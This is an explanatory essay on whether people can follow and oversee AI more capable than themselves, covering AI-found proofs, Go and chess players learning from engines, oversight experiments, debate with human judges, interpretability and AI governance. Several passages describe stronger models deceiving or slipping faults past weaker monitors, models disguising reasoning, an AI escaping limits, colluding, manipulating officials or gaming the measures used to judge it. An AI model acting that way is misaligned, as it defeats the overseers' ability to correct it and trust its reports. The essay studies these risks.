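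Conrad also had in mind a rival proof, a draft of more than 900 pages that a former student, Alessandro Masullo, had written without AI. Conrad had spent months reviewing it. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released the draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) and asked people to check it and fill any small gaps. Calegari thought this was a mistake, because the post seemed to carry the society's approval and because he had heard of overambitious claims by Masullo since about 2017. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, attempts to verify the draft were less successful, and substantial gaps remained.

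By December, mathematicians were certain of a proof that its author couldn't fully explain, but they were unsure about another that its author presumably could explain. An author's understanding makes a proof easier to discuss, but it is poor evidence that the proof is correct.

### Two results that experts simplified quickly

People took much less time to understand two AI results in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, which takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could reduce either exponent. On 5 October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that the exponents can be reduced to 1.9992 for 3SUM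 and 2.9995 for APSP.

The new 3SUM method has negligible practical benefit. Ignoring other overhead, it reduces the work for a list of n numbers by a factor of n^0.0008, which is a saving of less than 2% for a billion numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the method to halve the work. The result matters because it showed that the old assumption was false, and researchers had used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

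An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. This is good evidence that they understood it, because improving an argument requires knowing which parts are essential. Readers therefore received the proof from two people who could explain it.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis there is a fixed number c > 0 such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst cases. The new algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0 once n is large enough. OpenAI released a Lean proof with it, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported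 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

These results were probably easier to follow because each was about a single algorithm, in a field where the leading experts already knew most of the techniques. The Riemann proof draws on many parts of number theory, and few people know all of them. How a proof was released also affected how easy it was to follow. OpenAI's AI proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and the company published it with a 199-page paper that its model had written. The explanation frustrated researchers, but within weeks they had analysed the proof and recognised many familiar ideas.

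Famous problems also attract far more attention than others, so few of the 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once on 6 October will have experts competing to simplify them. If each result took one mathematician a month to understand, the full set would take almost 59 years of work. Mathematicians could be able to follow any individual AI proof and still fall further behind each year, because AI can produce proofs faster than they can study them.

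### Why mathematics may be the easiest field

So far, there is no sign that the Riemann proof contains an idea no human could grasp. It uses some theorems that people had already published, and its length fell by a factor of more than a hundred in five days. It was hard to follow mostly because it was long and disorganized. However, AI systems did most of the shortening and much of the explaining, so mathematicians came to understand more of the proof largely by asking AI for help. They could rely on that help because they had several advantages that people in other fields rarely have.

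Mathematicians could change the proof without fear of breaking it. According to Techno-Science, researchers can check automatically whether a simplified argument is still valid. If Sernau's team merged two steps that didn't belong together, Lean would reject the result at once. An engineer who simplifies an AI's bridge design has no such test, and may remove a part that the bridge turns out to need in high winds.

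Mathematicians also knew exactly what the proof was supposed to establish, because people had written the statement in 1859 and studied it ever since. Everything the argument depends on is in the code, so a mathematician stuck on the theta tower can keep expanding definitions until every step is elementary, whereas a researcher may need years of new experiments to understand why a drug works.

They were in no hurry either. The hypothesis is just as true without a short and illuminating proof, so nobody will be worse off if finding one takes five more years. Slijepčević believes such a proof exists. Several elegant partial arguments each lack a piece or two, which he hopes to take from Claude and Alpöge's proof. But simplification can stall. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list of arrangements in the proof of the four-colour theorem to 633, which was still far too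 many to check by hand.

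## How well people follow stronger systems outside mathematics

Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but no program can do the same for a Go move, a drug trial or a bridge design. Outside mathematics, researchers have to measure understanding indirectly, such as by testing whether people play better after studying a machine's moves, or how often they pick the right answer to a question after stronger systems argue about it. The longest records come from board games, where machines overtook the best humans years ago and people kept playing.

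### Go after AlphaGo

Before playing Move 37 in its 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

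People no longer have a real chance against the best go programs in an even game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Even so, human play improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position they had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They then scored the human's move as

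quality = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move).

If KataGo's move in a game of Go gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97% for quality. The average quality of human moves had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

Professional Go players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier. Before AlphaGo, the move that took a game into an unrecorded sequence scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, even though other moves had also improved.

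Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the 60% that didn't. It also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a new sequence, so players couldn't have looked up the answer in advance. Memorising therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the tests don't show that players understood why the new style worked. They may have picked up good habits without knowing the reasons for them, like the Fijian women who avoid toxic fish.

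*Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence that the machines caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The review cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

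Professional Go players learned part of what they could from the machines fairly quickly, then mostly stopped improving. They also had advantages that few other professions have. A Go program will evaluate any move immediately, as often as a player likes, and nobody doubts that it is designed to win.

### What chess champions learned from AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves the ideas behind the machines' moves. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo, tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found many human concepts inside it, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that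 humans didn't have.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the plan AlphaZero preferred with weaker plans it had also considered, and searched for another list of numbers, v, for which

v · z(preferred plan) ≥ v · z(weaker plan)

at every step. The dot means that you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If one v passes this test in several positions, the preferred plans all have more of some property, even if nobody has a name for it. The researchers kept only the concepts that a less trained version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped those that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own.

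Four grandmasters who hold or have held a world championship title took part. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
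| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right because the study had no comparison group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, putting a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. Although the detour looks pointless, the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, and White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before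 studying the solutions, and two afterwards.

The players learned to find some of these moves, but nobody has said exactly what the concept is. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what its examples have in common, and they offer only a rough description involving weaknesses and the placement of pieces. Following an idea means being able to both use and explain it, so the grandmasters got perhaps halfway. The study also can't show whether some of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people, because the researchers discarded every concept that the weaker program failed to learn.

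### When the stronger system may be trying to mislead

Someone checking an AI's work can't always assume they know the machine's aims, as a Go player can. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) therefore treated oversight as a contest in which a stronger system tries to get something past a weaker monitor. Language models played both sides. The researchers used the results to give each model one Elo rating as a monitor and another as an opponent, and worked out how both ratings change with general ability.

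They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 Elo points ahead of the monitor in general ability. A chess player with a lead of that size would be expected to score about 91% of the points. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other contests, which involved spotting a deceiver, auditing computer code and containing an AI in a simulated crisis. All four estimates fell further as the gap grew. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would be right half the time.

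The effect of the gap in ability depended heavily on the task. On one set of debate questions, more capable models judged better but won no more often as debaters, which is what a supervisor would hope for. In the code contest, extra ability helped the side hiding a fault more than the side looking for it.

These estimates already allow for a remedy that some AI companies hope to use, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps are easier to handle, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that a monitor beats an opponent of equal general ability ten times out of eleven, and that the system people want to control is 800 points ahead. If both skills grow in line with general ability, the chance that a chain of n equal steps succeeds is

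P = [1 / (1 + 10^(2/n − 1))]ⁿ.

P is about 9% with one step, 25% with two, and 33% with four. It drops to 27% with eight steps because there are more chances to fail. No number of steps in this example raises P much above one in three.

The general pattern in these contests is more believable than any of the percentages. Role-playing by language models is weak evidence about real attempts at deception, and the contests used models from 2025 or earlier. People also have options that the monitors lacked, such as taking another month or refusing the work.

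### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 English speakers recruited online. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, then read an exchange between AIs or questioned a single AI, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

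| What participants had to go on | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Part of the 16-point gain from debate came from the judges' low starting scores. They began below 50%, so answering by coin toss the second time would have gained them almost nine points. Final scores are a fairer comparison, and by that measure debate beat the single adviser by about nine points. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong on more than 40% of questions.

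Voting helped because different people make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 61% of the time. With 101 judges, it would be right about 94% of the time. But a skilled debater could mislead most of the judges in the same way, and then adding more judges would help little. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help, as accuracy in the groups that did so went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

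Confidence was a useful but limited guide to accuracy. Among people who judged alone or before any discussion, those who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but they made only about a quarter of the judgments.

AI companies also use weaker AIs as judges, because people are slow and expensive. Debate raised the judging accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

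Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate therefore seems good at passing on facts, but there is much less evidence that it helps people judge reasoning too difficult for them, which they would need to do with a superintelligence. Experts also already knew the answers in this study, since otherwise nobody could have marked them.

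### Faults that people could have found

Oversight can fail even when the work is simple enough for people to follow. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python wrote short pieces of software with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers made sure the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

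The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and the six beginners 17%, though experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on those where they didn't. An obvious failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed the hidden fault 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, but only once out of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

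Most of these participants could probably have understood the code if they had read it slowly, but nothing prompted them to. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, which should have given them plenty of reason to check. Users of an AI that made one mistake in a thousand tasks would have far less reason to check, and its rare mistakes might be much harder to see.

Adding a human checker can make results worse. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. For example, if an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and a person overrules a tenth of its answers without being able to tell which are wrong, accuracy falls to 86%.

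People still add a good deal where they know something the AI doesn't. At OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully over four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers there still do nearly all the high-level planning themselves.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Even when scientists can understand everything an AI proposes, there may be too much for them to review. In *The Industrialization of Research*, an essay from the French research institute Inria, Jeannot (2026) notes that AI systems can explore many hypotheses at once, faster than any team of people, and warns that peer review could collapse under the volume of their output.

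Experiments could become a bottleneck as well. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month and now comes up with twelve will have 24 untested ideas after a year. It can work through them only by testing faster or choosing better which ideas to test. If it leaves the choice to an AI, its scientists may never look at most of the ideas the AI rejects.

Jeannot also worries that AI could produce theories that predict experiments extremely accurately but that no human can understand. He compares this to chess, where grandmasters trust an engine's move because the engine wins. Such a theory would still be a powerful tool, but scientists could no longer argue about it, extend it by analogy or recognise where it stops working.

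That last loss could be the most harmful. Suppose a model trained on years of records predicts the tides in a harbour to within a few centimetres. If the port builds a new sea wall, the old records may no longer apply. An engineer who knows why the water rises and falls there can say which predictions to distrust, while someone who has only the model must wait for a prediction to fail. Waiting may do little harm with tides, but with a new drug it could hurt patients.

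Jeannot's argument is a forecast, and he doesn't name a theory for which it has already come true. His nearest example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It makes useful predictions without giving biologists a simple account of why a protein folds as it does, but they can test any one of its predictions by experiment. Once scientists know that something can be predicted, they can still look for an explanation that people understand, perhaps with AI's help, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof. But they would have to do so without Lean to check whether a simplification had introduced an error.

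### Not understanding the system itself

Being unable to follow what an AI produces is a separate problem from being unable to understand the AI itself. Programmers fully understand the short program that works out perfect play in chess endings, yet grandmasters can't find a plan in some of its moves. Computer scientists could follow and improve the 3SUM proof without knowing what went on inside the model that found it.

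People don't need to understand the source of a piece of work if they can check the work itself. Otherwise, they have to decide how far to trust whoever made it, as most patients do with a surgeon. What kind of system an AI is and what it aims at therefore matter most when people can't check its work.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that nobody knows enough about how well people can follow stronger systems. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed", as Yudkowsky and Soares also do. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole system works. Pachocki adds that as systems become more capable, it gets harder to interpret the results of large training runs and to know exactly how capable the systems are. He has a commercial incentive to sound more confident,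 which makes his admission more credible.

Patients know a lot about surgeons from knowing people in general, even though nobody can fully describe a surgeon's brain either. Pachocki warns against assuming that AI will apply human principles to new situations as a person would, since it developed by a very different process.

In one small case, researchers did work out what a network had learned. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recalls a network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The network hadn't memorised the answers. It had converted the numbers into angles and added them by rotation, using identities such as

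cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Park points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they already knew this kind of mathematics. The largest models are many orders of magnitude bigger and may use methods that nobody would recognise. AI systems could help decode them, but people would have to decide whether to trust those systems' explanations.

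A simpler approach is to read what a model writes while it works on a problem. Many models reason in words before they answer, and OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish what they write there, so that training is less likely to teach them to disguise it. Pachocki calls this monitoring extremely important but says that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. This is partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to combine this monitoring with tools that look directly at the network's internal activity, and he thinks it may be possible to overcome the difficulties.

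People still have to decide whether to release these systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety document used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because writing one required that understanding. An AI can now write a document that looks coherent even if nobody understands the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the safety argument, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it when the evidence changes. The approver would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers. For the most capable systems, the list of things nobody understands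 could be the most useful part of the document, because it might include the system's goals.

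## Authority and consent when the governed cannot follow the reasons

Citizens can't refuse a tax or a prison sentence the way a patient can refuse an operation when she can't follow the surgeon's reasoning, so political philosophers require more of a government than correct decisions. Most of their theories rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled can understand each other. A king's ministers might know far more than his subjects, but a determined subject could in principle learn what they knew. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this rough equality of understanding *cognitive comparability* and argues that much of the theory of legitimate government fails without it.

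### Four accounts of legitimate authority

The American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. In his view, officials have to justify their use of power with public reasons, which citizens can assess whatever their religion or philosophy. Suppose a superintelligence redesigned a country's voting system for reasons that depended on an idea no human could understand. Citizens could neither accept nor reject those reasons, so the new system would fail Rawls's condition even if it worked well.

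Rost distinguishes two ways people could fail to follow an AI's reasoning. The reasoning may be opaque because people lack the tools to read it, a problem better tools could fix, or it may be incomprehensible even to people who can see all of it. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it reasoned only in ways people can follow.

People can find a policy in one way and justify it in another. An AI might search through millions of voting systems by methods nobody understands, then defend its choice with reasons any voter can assess. Mathematicians could trust simplified versions of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if the proof checker Lean had verified them, but voters would have no similar check on the AI's arguments. A sufficiently capable AI could probably write a persuasive case for a bad voting system.

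In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. A ship's captain who obeys a harbour pilot doesn't need to know why the pilot turns left. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would still want to choose their own spouse, for example, even if an AI could choose better.

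Of the four accounts, Raz's is the most favourable to a superintelligence, because people could obey the system without understanding its reasons. They would still need a way to tell that they were doing better under its orders, and Rost doubts they would have one.

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody holds uncontrolled power over you, even power they never use. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel. According to Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. To do that, they must be able to recognise when it abuses its power and stop it. A superintelligent ruler whose reasons people could not follow could therefore dominate them without ever harming anyone.

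Rost thinks such a ruler would have uncontrolled power simply because it was so much more capable than its overseers. But intelligence brings power only to an agent with some means of using it. An AI that could only advise, and needed officials to carry out every decision, would have less power over people than an ordinary police force. It might still be able to manipulate those officials, so restricting it to advice would reduce the danger without removing it.

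David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people know better than others what a government should do. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people should rule because they know better.

Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound in 2006. Caplan was sympathetic to giving economists more say over policy, and Estlund objected that reasonable citizens could doubt the economists' judgement. He said in *On Bosses* that his question was not rhetorical and that some bosses can be legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us."

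Caplan has a point, since a majority also forces people to obey. Estlund answers that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though not necessarily to people with crazy views. A superintelligence might meet this condition for some abilities. If it forecast floods better than anyone for 20 years, hardly any reasonable person would deny its skill. But reasonable people could still doubt whether it shared their goals, and that would be enough for them to reject it as a ruler.

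### Six tests for a governing AI

Rost combines these theories with work on institutions and AI safety to form six tests, and tries each on an existing institution before applying it to a superintelligence.

| Test | What it requires | Existing case | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to rule, with reasons people can assess | A sentencing algorithm | Fails, and needs new theory |
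| Accountability | It must explain its decisions and face penalties for bad ones | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | The EU's "yellow card" | Fails, but better design may help |
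| Resilience | Government keeps working if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided that they received warnings about its limitations. The developer kept its workings a trade secret. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. People could easily have understood COMPAS if the developer had disclosed how it worked, but the court required only the warnings.

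Central banks are easier to hold to account. Elected politicians leave interest rates to them, but the banks publish minutes, their officials testify to legislators, and politicians can replace their leaders. A bank that explains its decisions badly must still face questions from legislators and their staff, who know enough economics to tell whether it is meeting its inflation target.

In an emergency, the Romans sometimes appointed a dictator, who held nearly unlimited power for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Other Romans could watch a dictator and punish him if he stayed on. Those restraints later weakened, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

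The European Union shows how formal checks can fall short. Courts, governments and the European Parliament can all restrain the Commission, which nobody elects directly, but critics say voters still have little chance to oppose it politically. National parliaments can show a "yellow card" if they think a proposed law should be left to individual countries. The Commission then has to review its proposal but may keep it unchanged. Twelve parliaments showed a yellow card in 2012 over a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because national governments didn't support it.

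After the financial crisis of 2008, governments added regulations so that one failure would be less likely to cause others. The results were modest. For example, the international board that monitors the financial system can't enforce its recommendations.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence operating under generous conditions. It has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and have to renew it regularly. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job, so the failures in the table don't depend on it having hostile aims.

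Rule by an authority whose reasons citizens cannot follow fails the tests of legitimacy and non-domination, for the reasons Rost draws from Rawls and Pettit. Rost thinks neither problem has an institutional solution, because nobody has worked out what public justification or effective control would mean when citizens understand so much less than the authority.

This arrangement fails on subsidiarity because an AI that is better at nearly everything would always have a good case for taking on more. Legislatures might choose to give it more jobs, or let it exceed its mandate in a crisis and approve this afterwards. An independent body could help by ruling on the limits of the AI's mandate. The arrangement also fails on resilience because it relies on a single system. Several AIs with different objectives could check one another, but they might share blind spots or collude, and people would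 have to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

Passing the other two tests depends on research. To be accountable, the AI would need to explain its decisions in ways overseers could evaluate. To be corrigible, it would have to accept limits it could escape. Developers could try to make it value those limits, which is the alignment problem again, or build limits that no intelligence could escape, which nobody has shown how to do. Rost adds that the AI might choose to accept correction because it saw the benefits of keeping people's trust.

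### Why the checks would fail together

Legislators who don't understand a central bank's latest report can still replace the bank's head, so one check works even when another fails. Rost argues that if a superintelligence were too far ahead of people, several checks would all fail for that reason. Citizens couldn't understand its reasons well enough to endorse them, overseers couldn't evaluate its work well enough to hold it to account, and people couldn't recognise its abuses in order to contest them.

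Suppose that each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1% of the time. If they all fail whenever the overseers can't understand what the AI has done, all three miss it 20% of the time. Adding a fourth check that depends on the same understanding wouldn't help. A check that worked without it would help much more, such as a fixed date on which the AI's powers expire unless people renew them. That would still require people to be able to enforce the date.

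### Whether one failure is enough

Rost says an arrangement is inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests, but admits that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly. Taken literally, this rule would reject much of modern government, probably including the European Commission. It makes more sense to ask how serious the failure is and what the alternative would be. If nobody else could check compliance with a treaty on biological weapons, a country might reasonably accept an AI inspector that sometimes exceeded its mandate.

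The tests aren't equally important either. People who can shut an AI down can end an arrangement that turns out badly in some other way. If they can't, its passing the other five tests today is little assurance that it will pass them next year. So a clear failure on corrigibility seems enough by itself to reject an arrangement, at least for decisions with serious consequences. Rost leaves corrigibility out of the four structural failures because researchers might solve it, but a later solution wouldn't help a country that had already handed over power.

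A single failure is also more worrying in a superintelligence than in a central bank. If an AI's overseers can't evaluate its answers, they probably can't recognise its abuses either, so one known failure is evidence of others they have missed.

Rost considers the objection that tests based on democratic theory were bound to reject an authority that people can't understand. Rost replies that the tests gave varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that they are the right tests. Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept everything Rost says about Rawls and Pettit and still prefer the AI.

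### The case for deferring

People already trust their lives to reasoning they don't follow. Hardly anyone who drives over a bridge could check the engineer's calculations, and most patients couldn't say why a drug works. Anyone who insisted on understanding everything would have to do without most of modern medicine. If an AI really did make better decisions about hospitals or flood defences, refusing its help would also lead to avoidable deaths.

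Some objections to rule by experts would lose their force as well. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has reliable enough expertise. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that no group of people could have the knowledge and virtue needed to rule as guardians. A superintelligence might have the knowledge. Estlund's objection would still apply, because it does not depend on experts being ignorant.

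Trusting a doctor differs from obeying an AI government. Patients can refuse treatment or see someone else, and they and their doctor usually both want them to get better. Other doctors can also recognise bad treatment, so patients who defer to a doctor rely partly on a profession whose members understand each other's work.

Citizens also disagree about aims. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff argues that people in a diverse society may have reason to follow different experts, in which case no expert has authority over everyone. For example, a farming village and a large city might reasonably trust different AIs about how to share a river.

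A good track record can justify a lot of trust where decisions are frequent and their results are plain. Suppose an AI has managed a country's reservoirs through 300 storms without a disaster. If the risk of disaster were 1% per storm, its chance of such a run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so people could be fairly confident that the risk was lower. This assumes that future storms resemble past ones, and that the AI wasn't behaving well only because people could still overrule it. Countries rewrite their constitutions or go to war too rarely for any ruler to build up a comparable record.

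### Who could judge the record

Even a long record is useful only if somebody can interpret it correctly. Rost points out that a superintelligent authority would change the world it governed, which would make it hard to know what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures people used to judge it. If an AI ran the schools and test scores rose, the AI might be the only one able to tell parents whether children were learning more or it had become better at raising scores.

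In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that growing reliance on algorithms, even ones short of superintelligence, threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He defines "algocracy" as a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He is more concerned about systems too complex for people to understand than about governments that hide their use of data.

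Danaher fears that algorithms could make public decisions that citizens understand only in outline. He compares this to an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm saves space by putting each item wherever there is room on a shelf. The workers know roughly why Amazon does this, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plans their route. Danaher thinks citizens don't need to know every detail of a program that picks people for tax audits, but they need to know more than that it catches tax evaders. He thinks they must be able to question the factors it uses.

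He accepts that algorithms can bring large benefits. They may predict better than human experts, find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and perhaps treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore looks for ways to keep the benefits without losing human participation, and finds problems with each.

One response is to have people review the algorithm's decisions, as European data protection law already required in some cases. But some systems are too complex to review, and reviewing the rest takes specialists whom other citizens can't easily challenge. Danaher objects that this would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts. Rule by experts would still be an improvement, because experts are people, they often disagree in public, and governments can replace them. But review works only while the experts can follow the system.

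Another idea is to give everyone a personal AI that explains what other AI systems are doing. Many people now have a personal AI, but they still depend on the company that makes it. Danaher also notes that when teams of humans and computers competed at chess, top players could be a disadvantage to their team because they overruled the computer too often. People might likewise benefit most from a personal AI if they deferred to it.

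*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. It adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties as human officials do, so critics of algorithms need a new argument. But human officials choose to use an algorithm and enforce its decisions, and they still owe the public an explanation. That explanation becomes harder to rely on as officials understand less of what they enforce.

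Rost's suggestion to limit an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the results seems the most practical response. People can tell whether an AI keeps the lights on without understanding how it runs the power grid, but they would have far more trouble telling whether it had made their society fairer.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly over handing decisions to superintelligent systems in November 2026. On 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Altman had said earlier in the month that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch".

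Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) linked such remarks to Anthropic in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with discussions inside the company told Axios that a number of employees now agree that people will end up giving superintelligent AI authority instead of struggling to keep it, and that this would often be the right choice if done safely. The reasoning was that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people can, refusing it authority becomes irrational or even unethical.

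Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told The New York Times in February that people would want to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

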